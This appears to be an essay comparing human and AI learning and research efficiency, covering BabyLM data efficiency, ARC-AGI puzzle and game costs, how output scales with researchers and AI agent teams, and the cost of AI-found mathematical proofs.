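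*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that some entries beat the best methods of earlier years. It also reports that training computation did not fully predict performance, so some of the gains came from better methods. The winners included a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring words hidden during training, and a model that learned partly from a teacher's feedback.

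These models still fall well short of children. Choshen and colleagues report that it is hard to get models of this size to learn a new task from instructions or a few examples (in-context learning). Such models also learn only part of the rule that links "what" to the missing object in "what did she eat?", and often fail to extend it to related sentences. A model can therefore score well on pairs of sentences and still use language much less flexibly than a child.

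But the challenge doesn't purely test how much can be learned from 100 million words, because the entries use so little computation. The organisers chose not to limit computation, partly because entries probably use no more than a child has available. By the estimates in the table, an entry the size of GPT-2 Small, one of the organisers' reference models, uses about 300,000 times less than that.

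### Replacing data with computation

Developers with too little text and plenty of computation can train a larger model, repeat the text, generate new versions of it, or train several models and average their predictions. To measure what this achieves, researchers fit a curve to the model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text:

loss = E + A / D^α

Here D is the amount of data and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. A depends on the training recipe, and α sets how quickly more data helps. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the fitted values for three recipes were close together, with α between 0.23 and 0.24 and E between 1.89 and 1.96. If α and E are the same for two recipes, the better one is worth a fixed multiple of the data at every scale:

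data multiple = (A of the worse recipe / A of the better recipe)^(1/α)

With α at 0.235, ten times as much data reduces the avoidable part of the loss by only about 42%. Because the exponent is so small, a better recipe can substitute for a lot of data. A recipe that cuts A by a fifth has the same effect as 2.6 times as much data, and one that halves A has the same effect as 19 times as much. To make up for a 50,000-fold shortage of data, a recipe would have to cut A by a factor of 13, which is far more than a halving. The analysis is preliminary, and a curve fitted to small data sets may not hold at trillions of words.

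Repeating data also helps only up to a limit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives each repeated or generated token a value in fresh tokens, so both kinds of training can be plotted on one curve. In a made-up example where each pass through a text is worth 70% of the pass before, ten passes are worth 3.2 times the original text, and infinitely many are worth only 3.3 times. Further gains then require new data or a better way of using the old data. The paper distinguishes three regimes, in which computation, data or model size limits performance.

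### How fast the price has fallen

The computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has dropped steeply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier analysis of hundreds of language models, which found that better algorithms had improved efficiency by more than 4 orders of magnitude in ten years. The computation required therefore halved about every nine months. Over the same decade, developers increased the computation they used by 7 orders of magnitude.

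According to the newer study, only a minor share of the gain in the first figure comes from improvements that help small and large models equally, and the rest grows with scale. Suppose an old method needs C operations for some result and a new method needs C^0.9. The new method is 10 times as efficient when C is 10¹⁰ and 100 times as efficient when C is 10²⁰. Someone who measured progress only on the largest models would report a 100-fold gain, although a laboratory with a small computer would see a 10-fold gain.

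One such change is the move from LSTMs, networks that process text a word at a time, to the transformers behind today's language models. The other is a better rule for dividing a computing budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. The earlier rule, Kaplan scaling, put more of the budget into larger models, and its successor, Chinchilla scaling, puts more into training on additional text. So part of this saving in computation came from using more data, which made models less like children, who learn language from far less.

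The measured rate of improvement also depends on which older method is used for comparison, because transformers gain far more efficiency over an LSTM than over an earlier transformer. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance is still not fixed, but a single halving time is a poor guide to how much it has fallen for small models.

### The cost of learning a new rule

A model's loss on ordinary text depends on both what it knows and how well it learns. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to isolate the ability to learn, in line with his definition of intelligence. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, keeps some puzzles hidden so that models cannot memorise the answers.

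For ARC-AGI-2, the second version, the foundation paid members of the public $115 to $150 to attend, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* puts the average person's score at 60% and the cost at $17 per puzzle. The foundation also lists a human score of 100%, which means that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of as many as ten who tried it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). No single person earned that score. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* is a blog post on that figure, and its author knows of nobody who has solved all 120 puzzles in the set used to rank commercial models.

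On that same set, a system by Jeremy Berman scored 29.4% in September 2025 and cost $3,648 to run, or about $30 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek on 31 July 2026 scores 61.4% at 4 cents per puzzle. The cost per puzzle fell 760-fold in less than eleven months while the score doubled. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, Ryan Greenblatt's system scored 43% on 100 puzzles in 2024 at a cost of $40,000, or $400 per puzzle. The DeepSeek model scores 89% at 2 cents per puzzle, which is 20,000 times less.

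Cheaper chips, lower profit margins and better algorithms contribute to these price drops. Practice on similar puzzles may also contribute, since developers have had years to study the published ones. The prices also leave out most of the cost of training, which users share. Still, the DeepSeek model matches the average tester at about 1/400 of the cost.

The gap between people and models is much smaller when measured in energy. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% in the foundation's offline contest. It ran for up to twelve hours on four L4 graphics chips, which draw at most 72 watts each. The chips therefore used at most about 14 watt-hours for each of the contest's 240 hidden puzzles, which a 100-watt human body uses in under nine minutes. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's winner scored 91.25%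 on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 people in San Francisco, who got one attempt at each game they played. Every game had at least two winners, but most attempts failed. In the 25 published games, players won 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Results ranged from 10 wins in 10 attempts on the easiest game to 2 in 14 on one of the hardest.

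The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the number the median person takes. A model gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the median person. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next.

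The adapter matters because the standard software passes on only the notes a model saves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard conditions with 81.2%, according to Faisal. People remember their own reasoning between moves, so results with an adapter compare models with people more fairly, but the standard software is better for comparing different companies' models.

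GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and made 51.7% fewer moves on average, according to R&D World. A trained model can therefore need fewer observations than a typical person to learn something new, and it can sometimes do so without updating its parameters. Frieder's system keeps its parameters fixed during most of a run and records confirmed rules and failed hypotheses in files that it can reread.

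The human cost per game has to be estimated. If the unpublished games had as many players as the published ones, each person attempted about four games in a 90-minute session. People received a base payment of about $130 plus $5 for each win, so an attempt cost about $35 and a win about $80. GPT-6 Astra's run with the adapter cost $18,817. If it played half of the 110 unpublished games, that is about $340 per game, several times the human cost.

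| Test | Player | Result | Cost per puzzle or game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average person | 60% | $17 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Berman's system, September 2025 | 29.4% | $30 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| ARC-AGI-3, published games | Paid testers | Won 42% of attempts | About $35 |
| ARC-AGI-3, hidden games | GPT-6 Astra with adapter, September 2026 | 99.9% efficiency score | About $340 |
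| ARC-AGI-3, published games | baseline1, July 2026, score reported by its developer | 99.0% efficiency score | $16 |

The last row is less reliable than the others, because developers can study the published games before they test a system on them. It still suggests that the cost depends heavily on the software around the model. The cost also varies with reasoning effort, even for the same model and software. With the standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. More reasoning before each move led to fewer moves, which reduced the total cost.

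### Why people need less data

So the human advantage is mainly that people need little data to reach the point where they can learn quickly. Several explanations are plausible, and they can all be partly true.

Evolution may give babies a better starting structure. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of at most 2 bits each, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list the brain's 100 trillion or more connections, and much less than the trillions of words a model is trained on. But a useful bias can be short. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Nicky Case and Nora Danger report that their puzzle solver, which uses hand-written pattern detectors and no neural network, solved 13.33% of the published ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, on a par with the third-best entry in the 2025 contest.

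A model can also solve some ARC puzzles by learning from examples alone. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison favours built-in structure, but Case and Danger knew what kind of puzzle their detectors would face, whereas evolution could not have adapted the brain in advance to English grammar or calculus.

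Sight and action may also explain why people seem to need less data than models. The human eye's output is commonly estimated at 10 million bits per second. At that rate, a 14-year-old has received about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits during waking hours. Five trillion words, at two tokens per word, hold at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the child has had nearly 20 times as much data as the model, so people no longer appear to learn from less.

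Most of those visual bits are redundant, however, and they seem to do little for grammar, since children born blind also learn to speak. BabyLM offered a track with millions of captioned images, but no entry in it beat the organisers' baselines, and Choshen and colleagues cite this in explaining why they ended it as a separate track. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) attributes the poor results to current architectures' difficulty in combining images with text. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for reaching for things, dropping them and asking about them, so the results are stronger evidence against pictures as a shortcut to learning language than against the value of experiencing the world.

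Children can also choose what to learn by asking about whatever confuses them, while a model in ordinary training gets the next batch of text, however familiar. Good questions can greatly reduce the number of observations needed, as in the search for a faulty component. But BabyLM's interactive entries have not yet beaten the best entries trained without interaction. In ARC-AGI-3, where the player chooses every experiment, GPT-6 Astra needs fewer actions than most people, so trained models can choose experiments well. It is still unclear whether models would need less text if they could choose it from the start of training.

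The remaining explanation, that the brain has better learning rules, has the most direct support. Changes to architectures and training objectives produced BabyLM's most reliable gains, and the fitted curves imply that even a modest improvement in training methods would greatly reduce the data needed. But researchers have not found a method that comes close to closing a 50,000-fold gap. The brain also does much more computation per word, so the effect of better rules may be hard to separate from the effect of more computation. Training a model on 100 million words with 10²³ FLOP or more would show how much of the gap remains when computation is increased. If the gap stayed large, starting structure and experience of the world would become the stronger explanations.

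### One field or a thousand

All these comparisons set one person against one model, and the two don't learn the same things. The 14-year-old can hold a conversation but can't write legal contracts, prove theorems or translate Dutch. Each of these skills takes a person years of further study, and few people master more than two or three. A frontier model learns something about nearly all of them in a single training run.

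Suppose a model matched specialists in 1,000 fields. Each specialist hears 100 million words in childhood and then reads up to 1.2 billion more, a generous upper limit that assumes 40 years of full-time reading. Together the specialists take in 1.3 trillion words. A model that needs 5 trillion words uses about 4 times as many as they do, compared with 50,000 times as many as one child. But a thousand human lifetimes of learning take about 10²⁷ FLOP, which is more computation than the estimate for GPT-6.

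If the model matched specialists in only 10 fields, it would use almost 400 times as many words as they do and 10 to 70 times as much computation. The result therefore depends on how many fields the model has mastered. This is hard to measure because a model can pass a field's examinations and still lack skills that practitioners learn on the job.

Some of the saving is real however one counts the fields. A thousand specialists must each learn to read, count and reason before specialising, while a model learns these skills once. The specialists' total also includes the same textbook once for every specialist who reads it. But someone who wants help in only one field benefits little from the rest of what the model knows, except where knowledge carries over between fields.

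## How research output grows with the number of researchers or AI agents

A thousand specialists working together can achieve more than they would alone, or they can get in one another's way. If human research communities waste much of their effort, they are easier for AI to match than their size suggests. Economists have estimated how a field's output grows as it adds researchers, and computer scientists have recently studied the same question in groups of AI agents.

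### The idea production function

The usual model treats new ideas as the product of researchers and earlier ideas:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) traces the model to 1995 work by the economist Charles Jones.

The exponent λ describes how the rate of progress depends on the number of people working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate, because some of them duplicate one another's work or add less for other reasons. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce ideas ten times as fast.

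The exponent φ describes how much earlier ideas help researchers produce new ones. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep the stock of ideas growing by the same percentage every year. If φ is between 0 and 1, earlier ideas help less than proportionally. With φ = 0.5, a stock four times as large lets the same researchers produce ideas twice as fast, but its percentage growth rate halves. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder.

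Better communication might raise λ, but a low φ is a property of the subject, so a machine studying the same subject would face it too.

### Eighteen times the researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity as percentage growth per researcher. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or 35% growth a year. To measure effort, they divided the combined research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers by the average pay of university-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

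"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports similar declines in the productivity of research on crop yields, cancer and heart disease. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up that reached the same conclusion outside the United States.

Petter Holme cites diminishing returns like these in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* as evidence that collective intelligence does not scale, but the chip figures also show how much a growing community can achieve. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. Each researcher in 2014 added more than 160,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as a researcher in 1971. Productivity fell only because Bloom and colleagues count an idea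 as a fixed percentage improvement. They acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The measure of research effort is also uncertain. Counting each firm's research only in proportion to the share of its patents that are for chips reduces the 18-fold decline to 8-fold, while a broader count raises it to 26-fold. If the data omit research by early firms that have since disappeared, the true decline would be smaller.

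Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that much of the downward trend arose because research drew in less talented people as it expanded, which substantially lowered researchers' average ability. That part of the decline would be temporary, ending once research stopped growing as a share of the workforce. Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for differences in talent by measuring effort in money, on the assumption that less able researchers earn less. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu's work as a reason to doubt that this adjustment is enough.

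Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute how research output is measured. They find that firms now obtain more patents per unit of research, and that growth in a firm's patents is still associated with growth in its output per worker. The growth that firms achieve apart from their patents has declined. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because legal changes can make them easier to obtain. But if most of the extra patents were worthless, the link between patents and productivity should have weakened, and Fort and colleagues find that it has stayed fairly steady.

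### Two explanations that fit the same data

Even perfect measurements of steady growth could not show whether duplication or difficulty caused the decline. When L and A both grow at constant rates, the model requires

λ / (1 − φ) = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

For chips, the right-hand side is 35% divided by 6.8%, or about 5. That fits λ = 1 and φ = 0.8, which means no duplication and a subject that gets harder fairly quickly. It fits λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9 equally well, which means a lot of duplication and a subject that gets harder more slowly. The two versions give different growth rates only if the number of researchers changes suddenly. If it quadrupled overnight, growth would jump from 35% a year to 140% in the first case and 70% in the second.

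Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for simplicity and say there is no agreed value. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews of many earlier estimates, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers and weaker ones to a growing stock of ideas. This favours the version with more duplication. But Erdil and colleagues also report that often no measure of research effort fits the data better than setting λ = 0, which would mean that researchers make no difference. This shows how poor the data are, so no single estimate deserves much weight.

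### Longer training and larger teams

A growing stock of knowledge also takes longer to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) calls this the burden of knowledge. According to Bloom and colleagues, his 2009 study found that inventors were older when they obtained their first patent and that research teams had grown. Someone who retires at 65 has 40 years for research if they start at 25, but 35 if they start at 30. Researchers can avoid some of the delay by specialising more narrowly, but then a project needs more of them, and they have to explain their work to one another.

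Larger teams may also do a different kind of work. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each one by how later work cited it:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its sources, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the sources. If 10 later works cite only the paper, 5 cite both and 5 cite only the sources, D is 0.25. A high score suggests the paper replaced what came before. Scores fell as teams grew, mostly because the same people did less disruptive work in larger teams.

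The measure has since drawn criticism. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli showed that longer reference lists lower D regardless of a paper's content, because they give later authors more chances to cite one of the paper's sources. In their analysis, the effect of team size on D was very small and changed direction at about eight authors. A low D also doesn't imply waste, since a large team scores low when it does the necessary work of confirming and extending an earlier discovery.

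Experiments on small groups address communication more directly. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in performance. This factor was only weakly related to the members' intelligence scores. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took turns speaking.

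Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others (2021) analyzed 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor and concluded that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups, while turn-taking had no effect. If Woolley and colleagues are right, many groups could do much better with the same members, whereas Bates and Gupta's findings would imply that changing how a group talks achieves little. Bates and Gupta's sample was far smaller, but the larger analysis includes the original team's own studies, so the question remains open.

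### The same budget, divided among agents

Experimenters can control groups of AI agents much more closely than groups of people. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task, all with the same total computing budget. Using a team had an average effect of −0.3%, but the results varied greatly.

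Teams did best at financial analysis. One agent could read regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the reports on its operations, and a coordinator combined the results. This arrangement performed 80.8% better than a single agent. Teams did worst at crafting objects in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. They scored 39% to 70% lower than single agents. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

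Communication used up much of the budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team with a coordinator took 27.7, and a team with both a coordinator and direct messages between members took 44.3. Coordination mistakes, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator alone and 12.4% with the combined arrangement.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a task's problems. The part of their statistical model that directly captures this threshold failed their strictest check, but the rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of AI model and task on two software benchmarks. If the threshold holds, teams become less useful for any given task as AI models improve.

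Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, separated the limits set by a task from the costs of coordination. They started from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for the greatest possible gain in speed:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here, s is the number of workers and p is the share of the work they can do at the same time. Five workers can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if p is 90%, 1.7 times if it is 50%, and 1.2 times if it is 20%. Even an unlimited number of workers could at most double the speed if p is 50%. These limits apply even if communication takes no time or effort.

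Teams of up to five agents then worked on sets of 20 programming jobs that depended on one another to different degrees. When the experimenters assigned the jobs in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents divided up the work themselves, the median fell to 0.88, slower than a single agent. They overwrote one another's files and started jobs before the ones those jobs depended on were done, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. One advantage of self-organised teams was that a fast agent could take over work from a slow one. On the most sequential jobs, even teams with assigned work were only 13% faster than a single agent and used 5.8 times as many tokens.

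Adding agents makes coordination harder. Five agents form 10 pairs that might need to talk, and 50 agents form 1,225. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that token use grows with the square of the number of agents, while performance first rises and then falls. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) finds that going from 10 to 20 agents usually increases total output but reduces output per agent. A coordinator who talks to 50 agents needs only 50 connections, which is partly why human organisations have managers. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that organising agents into a fixed structure limits the loss from coordination.

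### When five agents are worth 33

The strongest results for teams come from open-ended problems where agents can check their progress. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave identical agents a shared log and let them work without a leader on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. Five communicating agents completed 8.0% of their attempts at whole games. Taking the best result from five separate agents gave 2.2%, and it took 33 separate agents to match the team.

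A single agent with five times the usual number of actions did not match the team of five either. In one game, the team won 65% of the time, while 64 ordinary single agents and the one with the larger budget never finished. But when the five agents had to share one agent's usual number of actions, they did worse than a single agent. Each member needs enough resources to discover something worth sharing.

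In these results, going from three agents to five raised the success rate from 4.6% to 8.0%, which suggests a λ of about 1.1 if success counts as output. But the larger team also wrote about three times as many tokens, 24 million instead of 8 million, and measured against tokens, λ is only about 0.5. Two points are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that the same team can have increasing returns to members and diminishing returns to computation.

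The gain came from only four of the 25 games, and communication reduced progress in seven. The agents also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes these games alone, whereas GPT-6 Astra completes them without a team. This fits Kim and colleagues' view that teams matter most when a single agent is weak.

Park and colleagues also had agents pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touched the most neighbours, but its own program was too slow. A second agent read the suggestion and wrote a faster program, and a third improved the rule by also counting contact with the walls. The best team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents. On a set of computer tasks with no reliable way to rank partial solutions, two agents that communicated did no better than two that worked separately.

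*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent, four separate agents and four communicating agents at equal cost. All three arrangements eventually stopped improving. Each agent made smaller and smaller changes as its record of past attempts grew. On one programming contest problem, letting a stalled team continue improved its best score by 1.4% for $24.67, while deleting everything except the best solution and restarting from it improved the score by 9.2% for $15.32.

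Periodically deleting their history also helped single agents, though less, with a gain of 4.5%. Over the whole budget, teams that did this beat single agents by 22% and separate agents by 10%, on average across four tasks. Each result is based on only three runs, but the teams did better on every task. Extra computation helped little when an agent kept returning to its old approach, whether it worked alone or in a team.

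### Counting independent opinions

Agents that share a model also tend to give the same answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent opinions a group really contains:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. If ρ is 0.5, 30 agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more agents can never raise that above 2. On hard multiple-choice questions, the answers of one model's agents had a correlation of about 0.97 before the agents communicated, which makes 30 of them equivalent to about 1.03 independent agents. On mathematics problems, 30 agents were equivalent to about 6 independent ones when they did not see one another's answers, but to only 1.8 after a debate.

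Debate corrected some mistakes, but agents improved about as much when they saw irrelevant answers from other questions, so most of the benefit seems to come from thinking again. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiments also used questions with one right answer and gave agents no way to test their ideas, unlike the tasks on which Park and colleagues' teams did well.

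Mixing different models helps in some cases. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. But Kim and colleagues found little benefit on a web research task, where mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. A different opinion helps only if the team can tell when it is right. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than they could have, even when told which member was the expert, because they settled on a compromise.

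### How much of the waste could machines avoid?

The burden of knowledge is clearly lighter for machines, because a copy needs no training of its own. Copying also prevents the fall in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu describe, since the thousandth copy is as able as the first. Neither advantage depends on better communication, and both would help even if λ were already 1.

High bandwidth does not by itself make a team of AI agents efficient. Agents read far faster than people, but they still have to compress information into messages, and Mieczkowski and colleagues' self-organised teams lost time even though their messages were fast and easy to send. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might one day exchange their internal states directly. That could reduce the loss of detail, but two agents would still have to decide which of them should edit a file.

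Shared memory has mixed effects for a similar reason. Park and colleagues' agents used a shared log to build on one another's discoveries, while Tan and colleagues' agents did better after losing most of their records. People forget, retire and make room for newcomers without anyone planning it, but developers have to design a group of agents to discard records or start afresh.

Human research is therefore inefficient partly because of people and partly because of the problems they study. The order in which steps must happen limits any group, as Amdahl's law shows, and a subject with a low φ gets harder for everyone. In the chip industry, the avoidable part could be large or zero, depending on λ and φ. If λ was 0.5 and φ was 0.9, 18 times as many researchers did only about 4.2 times as much effective research, because the rest of their effort overlapped. Without that overlap, about 4.2 times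 as many researchers would have been enough to keep Moore's law going. If λ was 1 and φ was 0.8, there was no overlap to remove, and any community would have needed the full 18-fold increase.

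## What AI discoveries have cost beside human research

Mathematics is the best field available for comparing the costs of AI and human research. AI systems wrote many of their 2026 proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so these proofs are almost certainly correct. Some of the costs are also public.

The published costs leave a lot out. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, summarises four gaps in the evidence that the mathematician Terence Tao listed in a 2026 lecture. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used. It is unclear how much human mathematicians guided the work, and part of a new solution may already have been in the literature. Because failures go unreported, the cost of a successful attempt is a poor guide to the cost of a discovery. A better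 measure is total spending divided by the number of successes.

### Prices with and without the failures

AlphaProof Nexus, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write Lean proofs and revise them until the checker accepts one. It attempted 353 open problems from the collection of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* gives the cost as a few hundred dollars per problem, but the cost per solution is higher because it includes the failed attempts. If each attempt cost $300, all 353 cost about $106,000, or about $11,800 per solved problem.

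Adamczewski and Bloom count fewer successes. The nine formal statements belong to seven problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. Of the other three, one depends on the meaning of "density", one has three parts of which the system settled two, and the system proved only a variant of the last. With four successes, the cost is $26,500 each.

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on subjects such as sphere packing, group theory and quantum games. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 per result. (Willison (2026) took the $2,000 to be the price of each one.) The $2,000 total uses the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra, the model that found the results, later went on sale at about twice those prices.

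The $2,000 figure also excludes failed attempts. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success. Without knowing how many problems it tried, nobody outside the company can calculate the cost per success.

OpenAI's October release allows a rough estimate of the cost per result. It consisted of 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which they convert very roughly to 1 million to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost $1,100 to $10,800 with the failures included. OpenAI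 counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, so on the same assumption each full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000.

Epoch AI ran the most carefully controlled test. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Each had to be important enough that a person's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models tried each conjecture once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Astra's cost comes to about $10,000 per success.

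Counting failures, settling a problem in these projects seems to cost thousands or low tens of thousands of dollars. At $50 an hour, $10,000 pays a skilled person for 200 hours, or five weeks, and few mathematicians could promise to settle a problem of the kind Bloom chose in that time.

### Where the money goes

Epoch AI made many further attempts at the same 68 conjectures, some with larger budgets, and Astra resolved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five conjectures resolved. The 14 successful attempts (some conjectures were resolved more than once) together cost about $4,600, so about 98% of the money was spent on failed attempts.

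The difficulty varied widely between conjectures. Astra disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271. It proved two others in only one of three attempts. The 172 completed attempts on 56 of the unresolved conjectures produced nothing.

Anyone who knew in advance which problems a model could solve could therefore avoid almost all of the cost. After OpenAI announced its ten August results, the mathematician Levent Alpöge gave the same problems to Claude Fable, an older model from his employer, Anthropic. With a generic prompt and no internet access, Fable solved five of them in about a day, according to Mowshowitz. Alpöge already knew from the announcement which problems to try, and much of the money spent on failed attempts goes toward finding that out.

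The human side of the comparison has the same gap, because mathematicians also abandon most of their ideas and rarely record the hours. Henry Yuen, whose reaction to the August results Mowshowitz quotes, spent a couple of years as a graduate student on one of the ten problems, on quantum games. In 2016 he proved a weaker version of the theorem that Astra has now proved. A fair estimate of the human effort behind a solution would include those years and the time of everyone else who tried.

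The cost of solving a fixed set of problems has also fallen quickly. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple program that lets a model write Lean, see the errors and try again. The test used 100 research-level problems that mathematicians had already solved. A DeepMind system had solved 66 of them with a limit of $100 per problem. The new program matched that result with a limit of $25 per problem using Gemini 3.1 Pro, and less than $9 using GPT-5.6 Sol. If each unit of intelligence required a matching amount of energy or effort, an elevenfold fall in cost on the same problems would be hard to explain, unless the missing energy or effort had moved into training.

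The same program settled eight of 236 problems listed as open, or 3.4%. That is close to AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5% and Astra's 3% on Bloom's list, although the lists differ too much in difficulty to rank the systems. Elaborate software doesn't seem essential. *Eureka* (2026) notes that a basic loop of writing and checking solved all nine problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

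### Two problems with much larger bills

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that their solutions can develop a singularity, a point where the flow becomes infinitely fast in a finite time. The model ran as up to 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. If all 10,000 ran throughout, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, about as many as 440 full-time workers do in a year.

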